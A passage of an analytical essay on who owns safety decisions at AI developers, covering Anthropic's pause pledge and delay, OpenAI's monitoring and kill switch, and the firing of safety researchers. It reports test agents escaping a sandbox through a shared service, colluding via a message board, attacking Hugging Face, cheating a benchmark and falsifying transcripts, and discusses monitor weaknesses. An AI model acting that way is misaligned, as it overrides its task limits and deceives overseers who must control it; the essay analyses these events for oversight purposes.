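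Anthropic admits in the same filing that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors that don't adopt similar ones. Wang and Soni add that Anthropic calls safety work "resource-intensive", is uncertain about the returns, and has to divide limited funds between that work, computing power and expensive staff. Its choice is much like the one facing the employer Holmström and Milgrom describe, because quarterly accounts show the return on a new AI model but not on a prevented accident.

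There are also commercial reasons to delay. Anthropic warns that it may discover a model's abilities only after release, and then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A reviewer who wants a two-week delay could make this argument to a chief financial officer. It is strongest for faults that customers would notice and blame on Anthropic, and much weaker for a danger that is unlikely, enormous, or hard to trace to one company's model.

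### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

A developer can protect a safety decision from commercial pressure by making it in advance. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic pledged not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. Amodei hoped this would push competitors to make similar commitments, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did publish similar policies, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company* (2024).

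Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, regardless of what rivals did. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei makes the related argument that not building the technology could leave it to authoritarian governments.

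Anthropic's history gives the argument some support. In the summer of 2022, the company finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei later said he suspected the decision was right, but that this was "not totally clear-cut".

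Whether a rival's recklessness justifies a launch depends on the kind of danger. Suppose the invented firm's model carries a 1% risk, and a rival has already released a model with a 2% risk of causing the same amount of harm. If the danger is that a terrorist gets help from whichever model has the weakest safeguards, the terrorist will use the rival's model, and launching the safer one adds very little risk. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each model adds its own chance of disaster. With both in use, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%. Holding back its model would cost the firm $40 million, but it would reduce that chance to 2% and avoid nearly $100 million in expected harm, so the firm should wait.

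So "others will do it anyway" is a much better argument about misuse than about loss of control. Anthropic also argues that falling behind would reduce its influence over the rest of the industry. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that influence requires being in front. He points out that a company can set an example on safety from second place, and that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing itself. He seems right about setting an example, since rivals copied Anthropic's scaling policy when Anthropic was still one of the smaller developers. But a company in second place might not keep the staff and computing power it needs to study the most advanced models.

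Other critics question Anthropic's motive. In June 2026, the company said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. A blogger replied in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) that a pause would be convenient for a company already earning billions, since the revenue would continue. One sceptic told Scientific American that Elon Musk would never slow down. If that is true, Anthropic would never have to act on a pledge to pause only when everyone else does, but Musk's refusal would also support the company's claim that pausing alone would achieve little.

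The pledge had been weakening before 2026. The 2023 policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections without having fully defined level 4, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later said it had defined the capabilities that would require level 4, though not the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

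Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends this kind of revision by comparing early safety commitments to a rough first version of a product, which a company releases and improves as it learns. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company.) Knowledge of AI risk is changing quickly, and a promise from 2023 could easily prove badly designed. But a promise to pause is supposed to hold when keeping it becomes expensive. If the company can revise it at that point, a reviewer has little to rely on in an argument with the chief executive.

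### Anthropic's November delay

Nine months after it dropped the pledge, Anthropic delayed a training run anyway, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, says that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

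Amodei presented the delay as Anthropic's own initiative. He said that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. There was no known objector whom the company had to heed or overrule. The delay will last at least six weeks, and Amodei said he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January, so management judges when it should end.

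*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, by Mathur, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The company had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Moving engineers away from making models more capable is a real sacrifice, and more convincing than a change of date alone. But smaller-scale research continues during the pause and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

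Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that Anthropic also held back the general release of some new models because its safeguards against misuse weren't strong enough. This is closer to a reviewer objecting to a launch, since the company had finished the models and identified a weakness in a particular set of controls. It had done something similar with Mythos, a model that was very good at finding software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei said Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months.

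The sharpest criticism of the November announcement, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that outsiders never saw the original training date and won't see the new run begin. Anthropic had also disclosed some of the news already, writing in its October prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining by more than a month. During the delay, the company kept releasing products, including new versions of its Fable and Mythos models ten days before the listing.

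The writer accepts that the delay is probably real, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR's staff, who have broad access inside Anthropic, could presumably also check the dates. Checking whether the company had planned to start in November, and would have been ready, would be harder.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, which gives no support to the idea that shareholders will revolt over a six-week delay. The rise doesn't show that safety delays raise a company's value, though, because a provider of stock indexes was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares.

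How far a delay sets a developer back depends mostly on its competitors. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of its lead. According to Tech Trenches, he also wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos.

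Another part of the announcement suggests how cautious a company thinks it can be on its own. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, though it can use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the minimum he proposes. The company calls its rule an experiment and may have other reasons to start small, but competition is the obvious one. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to build better AI, the work that a waiting period slows down. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

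### Objections that never become public

All these cases became public because a product visibly failed, a company announced a delay, or somebody talked to a journalist. Outsiders will probably never hear about an objection that was overruled if nothing obviously bad happened, or about one that a reviewer didn't raise because they expected to lose. Some good outcomes are also invisible to outsiders, such as when an engineer accepts an objection and fixes the problem the same day.

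This makes it impossible to estimate from public cases how often safety objections succeed. Suppose, as another invented example, that reviewers at a company object to twenty launches in a year. The company delays five launches and announces two of those delays. It overrules the other fifteen objections, and one of those launches ends in a public failure. A newspaper reader would count two successful objections out of three, when the true figure is five out of twenty.

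Even people inside a company may not know that a launch skipped its review. Roose (2024), in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, reported a claim by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After looking into it further, the company confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board hadn't reviewed the test beforehand. By then, about a year and a half after the test, Microsoft had long since released GPT-4 to Bing users around the world.

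## What did the 2026 test escapes show about control ownership?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running commands.) The incident is useful for studying control ownership because OpenAI published a detailed timeline, and its staff had several chances to stop the agents.

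The agents ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the damage. They reached the internet through Artifactory, a shared service that OpenAI ran so agents could install software, and also used it to leave each other messages. Between 11 and 13 July, they took credentials and code from Hugging Face's systems, apparently while looking for ways to cheat on their test, ExploitGym.

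### Four warnings

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes four occasions when staff noticed that something was wrong.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
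| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity at 12:03 UTC | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC |

Two groups had already seen the message board, but the leaders of the July response did not realize it existed. OpenAI acknowledges this gap in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and says it is still reviewing how it happened. If one person had been responsible for the risks of the test environment, both groups would have had an obvious person to tell.

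The on-call staff's advice in June is easier to understand, because an alarm about hacking seems less worrying during a hacking test. But the staff had also found that the agents were using a shared service to reach other parts of the network, which wasn't part of the test. OpenAI doesn't say whom the staff advised or whether they could have stopped the test themselves.

The decision to restart on 7 July probably mattered more. Responders had fixed the flaw that gave the agents administrator control, but by 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had found another way onto the internet. A restart after a security breach is a kind of release gate, and it is unclear who had to approve this one. Before the restart, a reviewer who knew what the team had seen in May could have asked whether anyone had tried to escape from the rebuilt environment.

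OpenAI was also slow to realise that its agents had attacked another company. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

Even after the alert on 19 July, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of a machine outside their container. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July, and four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family.

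### Who approved the reduced safeguards?

OpenAI does not say who owned the test environment or who approved running the agents with reduced safeguards. It treats the reduction as normal practice. If the classifiers that block hacking requests are on, a test measures how well they work rather than how well the model can hack.

That is a sensible reason to switch the classifiers off, but safety then depends much more on the sandbox. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour weren't running during these tests either. The company had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of coding agents and its largest training runs, which it considered riskier.

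Recording a risk acceptance for each new model would have forced someone to ask what made up for the missing safeguards. Under a standing practice, no one has to ask, even when the next model is much better at breaking out. The missing safeguards seem to have mattered a great deal, since OpenAI later found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.

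OpenAI's repair plan is the best evidence that ownership was unclear. The company promises "clear visibility and ownership" of safety, security and alignment concerns. It will specify which teams must join a response and clarify who has the right to pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. These commitments suggest that on-call staff in June did not know exactly who could make those decisions.

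### Who investigated?

OpenAI investigated the incident itself, with help from outside advisers such as the security company CrowdStrike. It also invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

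The three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had planned for two, but invited them back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could state publicly whether it had removed anything important. They said they had noted every important redaction.

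OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded its investigation process and planned repairs. The outside investigators therefore had no mandate to find out who owned the test environment, why the warnings in May did not lead to action, or who approved the restart. On those questions, the public has only OpenAI's account. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. They say this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

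Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning. The omission matters because the on-call staff in June may have misunderstood what they saw, lacked the authority to stop the test, or worried about annoying the researchers running it, and training would fix only the first of these problems.

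METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether particular training runs taught the models to misbehave and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would also need to interview the people who received the alerts, because model transcripts cannot show why a person decided not to act.

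### Ownership, challenge or engineering?

The newsletter AI Central argues that governance remedies do not address the engineering cause of the incident. In September, politicians and companies proposed a legal duty of care for developers, independent audits, and evaluators embedded in laboratories. AI Central objects that none of these proposals covers how to build a sandbox, fix flaws in shared infrastructure or run a capability test. It quotes Dan Guido, a security researcher at Trail of Bits, who called the incident "a containment failure with the safeties turned off".

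AI Central is largely right about the escape itself. The agents exploited flaws in Artifactory that OpenAI hadn't known about, and a clearer list of owners wouldn't have revealed them. OpenAI had also given many tests the same Artifactory credentials. Its training had sometimes rewarded the research model for getting around restrictions, which made the model more likely to try.

But engineering doesn't explain why the problem went on for so long. Agents first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May, and OpenAI began the final shutdown of the tests 54 days later. If staff had stopped the test on 27 June until somebody understood the message board, the agents probably wouldn't have broken into Hugging Face in July. Stopping it would have required a person with the authority to do so and a duty to use it when in doubt, but no new technology.

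There is less evidence that challenge failed, since nobody is known to have objected to the restart and been overruled. It seems more likely that nobody in a position to object had all the facts, which is primarily a problem of ownership. An independent reviewer might have collected those facts before the restart, but only if someone had told them it was planned.

AI Central also suspects that large developers favour these remedies because smaller rivals can't afford them. Even if that is true, the remedies may work. A system-level audit, for example, could test whether a sandbox blocks internet access.

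### When a supplier provides part of the test

Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's Claude also escaped testing, breaching three companies. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the breaches happened during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. eWeek also mentions a test incident at Meta.

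A misconfigured test is more clearly a failure of ownership than an attack through an unknown flaw. Nobody can check for an undiscovered flaw, but before each test an engineer can try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox, and cancel the test if the connection works. Somebody has to be responsible for that check. The staff Anthropic has since moved to security and monitoring could do it, but the transfers don't settle who must.

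Responsibility is harder to assign when several organisations contribute to a test. In OpenAI's test, outside researchers had written ExploitGym, and another company, JFrog, had written Artifactory. Some ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible, which the researchers hadn't intended. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. JFrog was responsible for repairing Artifactory, but OpenAI had decided to let hundreds of AI hackers use it. Only OpenAI could have noticed how the impossible tasks, the persistent agents and the shared service would combine.

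A developer can also hire a contractor to run the whole test. Suppose the contractor builds the sandbox and the developer supplies a model with its safeguards off. If the model escapes, both have a reasonable excuse, because the contractor believed the model was no better at hacking than the previous one and the developer believed the contractor had closed the network.

In such a case, the contractor is the control owner for the sandbox, but the developer should remain the risk owner because it knows most about what the model can do and chose to remove the safeguards. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also cut it off without touching the contractor's machines. The contract should let either side stop the test alone but require both to agree before it restarts. Otherwise, a contractor with a deadline could restart a test that the developer had stopped for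 good reason.

### The new rules for stopping a run

OpenAI's new rules make it much clearer when staff have to pause concerning activity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects such activity. If an agent seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

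The pause rule reverses the burden of proof. In June, the test continued because the on-call staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a similar alert at the highest priority should stop a test unless staff can "conclusively" show that the alert is harmless. But three teams share this duty, and the research team may want its run to continue. If the researchers are sure that an alert is false and the security team isn't, the word "conclusively" suggests that the run should pause. The rule would be stronger if it explicitly let any one team pause a run over the others' objections.

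OpenAI also had trouble stopping models quickly once staff had decided to. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system the company introduced in November. Each research job gets an identity number, and whenever it requests output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. Once someone withdraws permission, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests. Every job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run.

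Control Room moves an important control from the research teams to a central owner. OpenAI says its research code is too scattered, and changes too often, to hold critical safety protections. A researcher's careless code can no longer make a job harder to stop, at least if the job gets its output through the central system. Whoever approves the safety cases can now block research as well as launches, so it matters whether that person reports to the researchers.

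CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to stop a job. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms. The rest of the job can keep running after the model stops. A program that an agent has already started could presumably continue, especially on somebody else's computer.

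Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the inference computing (the computing used to run models) being monitored. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company hasn't disclosed what share of its total computing this covers. If OpenAI monitored a quarter of its inference, monitoring would add 5% to its total inference computing. Whatever the share, a research team can save a good deal of computing by persuading someone that its work doesn't need monitoring, so research teams shouldn't decide which work is exempt.

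### A replay and a real escape

To test the new monitoring, OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded activity from July. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. If staff had taken the full 30 minutes allowed before pausing, more than 29 hours would have remained before the breach.

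OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no one has published an independent validation. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs after the incident, it used hindsight to make its monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. If the monitors in the replay benefited from that work, they were tested on behaviour their designers already knew about.

The replay also can't test whether people would have acted on the alert. Staff had an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and advised against stopping. Sending the on-call team a realistic alert in the middle of the night, without telling them it is a drill, would test the human response, which is the part of the system that failed.

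A real escape on 20 September is better evidence. A model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company had cut the models off from the internet by the time training resumed on 1 October.

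In July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a shared service. In September, after what seems to have been a much smaller escape, it waited 11 days before restarting. The people responsible for stopping and restarting runs had clearly become more cautious. But two months after the company began rebuilding its sandboxes, one failed again, so clearer duties hadn't solved the engineering problem.

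### When AI systems do most of the monitoring

The new monitoring relies mostly on AI. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before a person responds. Simple classifiers called activation probes look for suspicious patterns inside the model. A second model reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. An investigating agent then reconstructs what happened and, for sensitive work, another automated check compares the transcript with network records. Frontier training runs skip the probes, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*.

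OpenAI needs some arrangement like this because its staff can't read everything the agents write. But each layer that can dismiss a case is another chance to miss a real danger. If the last three layers each forward 90% of the dangerous cases they see, only about 73% (0.9³) will reach a person. The real figure could be much higher, because an agent that misbehaves for hours gives the monitors many chances to catch it. To guard against misses at the first layer, OpenAI also forwards a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear.

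A monitor may also share the weaknesses of the model it watches, particularly if the company trained both in similar ways. In July, agents sometimes recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in because another agent told them to. A model that investigates agents by reading their messages could be persuaded by them too.

The agents also tried to falsify the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had researched how to alter their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts examined contained successful, though small, falsifications. OpenAI found no case where such attempts affected the logs that its monitors read. The two findings may refer to different records, but someone outside the research team should check this. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from ordinary security tools that watch networks and accounts and don't depend on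 an agent's own record of what it did.

Outside investigators face the same difficulty. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they delegated much of their analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. If investigators have to use the developer's models to read the evidence, they can miss the same problems the developer misses.

The tests of independence for human reviewers also work for an AI monitor if they are applied to the people who control it. Someone decides how sensitive the monitor is, how much computing power it gets, and when to switch it off. If that person also runs the research it watches, the monitor isn't independent, however sophisticated it is. OpenAI's monitors can now trigger a stop through Control Room without waiting for a person, so the choice of settings matters even more. The risk owner is accountable when a monitor wrongly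 stops a job or fails to stop one it should have, because a model can't be held accountable.

People also need to review what the monitors let through, because a responder who reads only the alerts will find false alarms but not misses. OpenAI says it audits its internal traffic and has people attack the monitoring system to find weaknesses, but it does this work itself. The assessments by METR and Apollo Research should give outsiders their first look at how much the monitors miss. The assessments would be more convincing if the assessors could choose which of the cleared transcripts to read.

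## What protects staff who object?

A power to challenge a decision only works if someone is willing to use it. If a reviewer keeps quiet about her objections because she is afraid of losing her pay, her access to information or her job, her approval looks the same as an honest one.

Suppose five people notice a flaw in a safeguard, and each has an independent 50% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 97%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 10%, the chance of any report falls to about 41%. In practice, people watch what happens to their colleagues, so one dismissal could stop all five from reporting.

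Confidentiality rules make it harder to protect staff who object. A developer has good reasons to stop staff from sharing model weights or designs, which a rival could copy and an attacker could exploit. But the evidence that a model is unsafe is often secret for the same reasons. A researcher who thinks a new design will hide a model's reasoning can't fully explain the problem without describing the design. The company can use the same rule against a spy or a reviewer with safety concerns, and outsiders will struggle to tell the two cases apart because the company can't publish the secret to prove its case.

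Staff may also stay quiet to avoid losing money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained publicly that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns.

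Even raising a concern with the board may be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company's HR department officially warned him for sharing a security memo with directors, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

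### The October 2026 dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had worked to keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, readable by people. Investigators had used chain-of-thought records to study the Hugging Face attack.

The fullest account of the events before the dismissals is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones.

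Balesni says the investigators suspected that Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, was the leaker. Greenblatt, who was also one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The security staff found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and fired them.

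The table gives the researchers' side, from their letter, posts and interviews.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Main technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | How he had communicated with METR, with no details | Talking to METR was his job |
| Mikita Balesni | Tests of model alignment, and a cross-company effort to keep models' reasoning readable | Talking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
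| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the programme of safety cases | Accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked |

Wang says she opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. Korbak says nobody at OpenAI put anything in writing. He believes the company fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express (2026).

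The three wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another oversight body, the Mission Advisory Council. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny being the source for the article in The Information. They also mention rumours about a "shared board-level memo", an allegation they say OpenAI never put to them. They urge the company to honour its promise to embed outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning readable, and write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They complain that conduct OpenAI treated as normal in September had apparently become a reason for dismissal by October.

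In a statement of 9 October, which Financial Express reproduces, OpenAI's research leaders denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. They said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", and described "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". The company also said that the researchers had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report.

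A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that Signal wasn't an approved channel but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, who received it, or which rules each researcher broke. It says it generally keeps employment matters private. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz is sceptical of the company but accepts that it may have legal, ethical and practical reasons for saying little. The researchers can't rebut evidence they say they haven't seen. A company can enforce a real rule selectively, so it would help to know how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal with outsiders.

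### What has happened since

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. Neither a reply nor a lawsuit by the researchers seems to have become public.

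OpenAI's research leaders, not the board committee, responded publicly to the researchers' letter. The committee can demand information from executives, so it could read the investigation file without making any secrets public. It could then say whether the evidence supported the dismissals and whether the researchers had criticized the people who ordered the dismissals.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company responded to his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If Bonta is right, regulators depend heavily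 on insiders willing to tell them what to ask for.

Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. His account is second-hand, and he is in a dispute with the company, but it is plausible because staff don't know what he did wrong and so can't be sure they won't do the same. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, criticised the company publicly at about the same time, but only after resigning.

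The dismissals may also make outside assessments less useful. Mowshowitz notes that under OpenAI's November agreements, assessors have no access to Slack, the company's internal messaging system, and can talk only to certain people. All three researchers consider this a retreat from Altman's promise of employee-level access.

### Reporting a concern inside the company

OpenAI told Axios in 2024 that it had an anonymous "integrity hotline" (*OpenAI insiders' call*). Its 2025 Preparedness Framework also lets any employee report a suspected breach through its Raising Concerns Policy. The framework commits OpenAI to investigating these reports, but doesn't require it to send each one to the board.

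At Anthropic, staff can report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer or bypass the officer. In the October 2024 version of the policy, Anthropic promised to keep reports anonymous, protect staff from retaliation, and let them take reports about the officer to the board. Anthropic also said it wouldn't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

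Google DeepMind's staff are covered by Google's general code of conduct, which directs employees to managers, human resources or an ethics helpline, and forbids retaliation. A helpline that mostly handles harassment and conflicts of interest may not have anyone who can judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was too easy.

None of the three companies appears to publish how many safety reports it receives or what it does about them. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that staff have few worries or that they don't trust the channel. Anonymity also has limits, because if only four people saw a test result, a manager can often guess which of them reported it.

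### What SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some staff at frontier developers legal protection. A case would go through these steps:

1. The person must be an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
2. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several listed ways, such as a model escaping its developer's control.
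3. The employee must tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.
4. The developer may not retaliate, or use a contract or policy to prevent the disclosure.
5. If the employee sues, they must show that the protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

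Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for these employees. The company has to give whoever made a report monthly updates, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except any whom a report accuses. From 2027, the attorney general has to publish anonymised totals of the staff reports his office reviews. These will be the first regular public figures, but they won't include reports that stay inside a company.

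SB 53 doesn't protect staff who take their concerns to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. It also may not cover a product engineer who happens to find a dangerous flaw, because assessing such risks isn't part of the engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking, but many of the risks that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking the law.

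The three researchers' jobs would probably have qualified them for protection under SB 53. Their warnings to managers might count as protected reports if they described a specific and severe enough danger. Their conversations with METR or Greenblatt would not count, at least under this part of the law. If one of them sued and met the initial burden of proof, OpenAI would have to produce evidence of the breach of trust it has so far declined to describe.

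### The stalled federal bill

In May 2025, Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act. It would cover contractors and both current and former employees, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect reports about breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. The last category matters most here because a company can fail to respond properly to a danger without breaking any law.

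Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November. Unless it passes before the new Congress meets in January, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as eager to investigate technology companies, though it is unclear what AI legislation they will pursue.

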